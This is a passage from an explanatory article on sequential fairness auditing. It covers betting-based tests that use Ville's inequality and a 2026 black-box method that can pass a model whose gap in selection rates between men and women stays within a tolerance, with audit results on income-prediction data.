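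$$K_t=K_{t-1}\left(1+\lambda_t(Y_A-Y_B)\right),$$

where $Y_A$ and $Y_B$ are the system's outputs for the two people and $\lambda_t$ is a stake that the gambler sets before seeing them. Suppose the outputs are decisions, with 1 for selected and 0 for rejected, and the stake is 0.2. The wealth rises by 20% if the system selects only the person from group A, falls by 20% if it selects only the one from group B, and otherwise stays the same.

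If the groups have equal selection rates, the bet is fair and the gambler can't expect to gain. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the gambler's wealth ever reaches 20 dollars is then at most 1 in 20. The auditor can therefore check after every pair, stop as soon as the wealth reaches 20 dollars, and report unfairness with a false alarm rate of at most 5%, even if the audit never ends.

If the system selects 50% of group A and 40% of group B, a gambler who always staked 0.2, the best fixed stake, would reach 20 dollars after about 300 pairs on average. In practice the gambler has to learn the stake from earlier results, so reaching 20 dollars takes longer. An ordinary test with a fixed sample needs about 385 people per group for 80% power. In experiments on credit, census and insurance data, Chugg and colleagues found that betting usually detected unfairness sooner than repeated permutation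 tests corrected for repetition. Without the correction, those tests gave far too many false alarms.

Given enough data, the method is certain to detect any fixed difference in averages, but it cannot establish that a system is fair. If the groups are equal, the gambler's wealth drifts without reaching 20, and the audit continues until the money or the data run out, which gives another non-significant result. Chugg and colleagues also describe a version in which the gambler bets that the gap is larger than some acceptable size. This avoids flagging trivial gaps, but the null hypothesis is still that the system is acceptable.

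*Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, by Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), adds a way for an audit to end with a pass. The method is for outside auditors who can only send inputs to a system and observe its outputs. The null hypothesis is that the gap is within a tolerance, here five points. After each query, the auditor compares the best-fitting explanation with a gap above the tolerance to the best-fitting explanation with a gap within it. The system fails if the larger gap fits the data 16 times as well, and passes if the acceptable gap fits 4.75 times as well. If neither happens within 4,000 queries, or before the data run out, the audit is inconclusive.

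Pitsiorlas and colleagues ran the audit 20 times on each of several models that predict whether people earn more than $50,000, using the Adult data and Californian survey data. They compared men and women on either the share predicted to have high incomes or the share of actual high earners the model identified. The table shows five of the results from audits in which the auditor saw only the final predictions.

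| Data and rate compared | True gap | Failed | Passed | Inconclusive | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, everyone | 17.2 points | 100% | 0% | 0% | 191 |
| California, everyone | 9.2 points | 75% | 0% | 25% | 2,349 |
| Adult, high earners | 7.5 points | 20% | 0% | 80% | 2,751 |
| California, high earners | 2.0 points | 0% | 70% | 30% | 2,711 |
| California, high earners, another model | 0.9 points | 10% | 90% | 0% | 1,257 |

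A test that can stop early finds large gaps quickly but usually reaches no conclusion when the gap is near the tolerance. A test that used the whole query budget was correct in at least 95% of runs for every model, so stopping early saves queries but makes the test noticeably less reliable.

Access to the model's logits, the raw numbers from which it calculates its probabilities, sometimes helped. For the Californian model with a 9.2-point gap, it reduced the average number of queries from 2,349 to 708. But this version of the audit compares average logits instead of selection rates, and the averages can match when the selection rates differ. For the model with a 2.0-point gap among high earners, the audit with logits was mostly inconclusive, whereas the one with predictions usually passed the model.

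A pass from this method is weaker evidence than an equivalence certificate. The two thresholds come from a classical formula that aims to fail at most 5% of fair systems and pass at most 20% of unfair ones, so passing a system takes less evidence than failing it. Pitsiorlas and colleagues do not claim that these error rates hold exactly for their test. None of the unfair models in the table passed, but their gaps were all at least 2.5 points above the tolerance, and models with such large gaps are the least likely to pass by mistake.

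Betting could provide the missing guarantee if the gambler bet against unfairness instead. The gambler would place one bet against the hypothesis that group A's rate is at least five points higher than group B's, and another against the hypothesis that group B's is at least five points higher. The auditor would certify the system once both bets had reached 20 dollars. If the true gap were five points or more, at least one of the bets would have at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 dollars, however often the auditor checked. If the groups had equal rates near 50%, certification would take at least 1,200 pairs on average, even with the best fixed stake.
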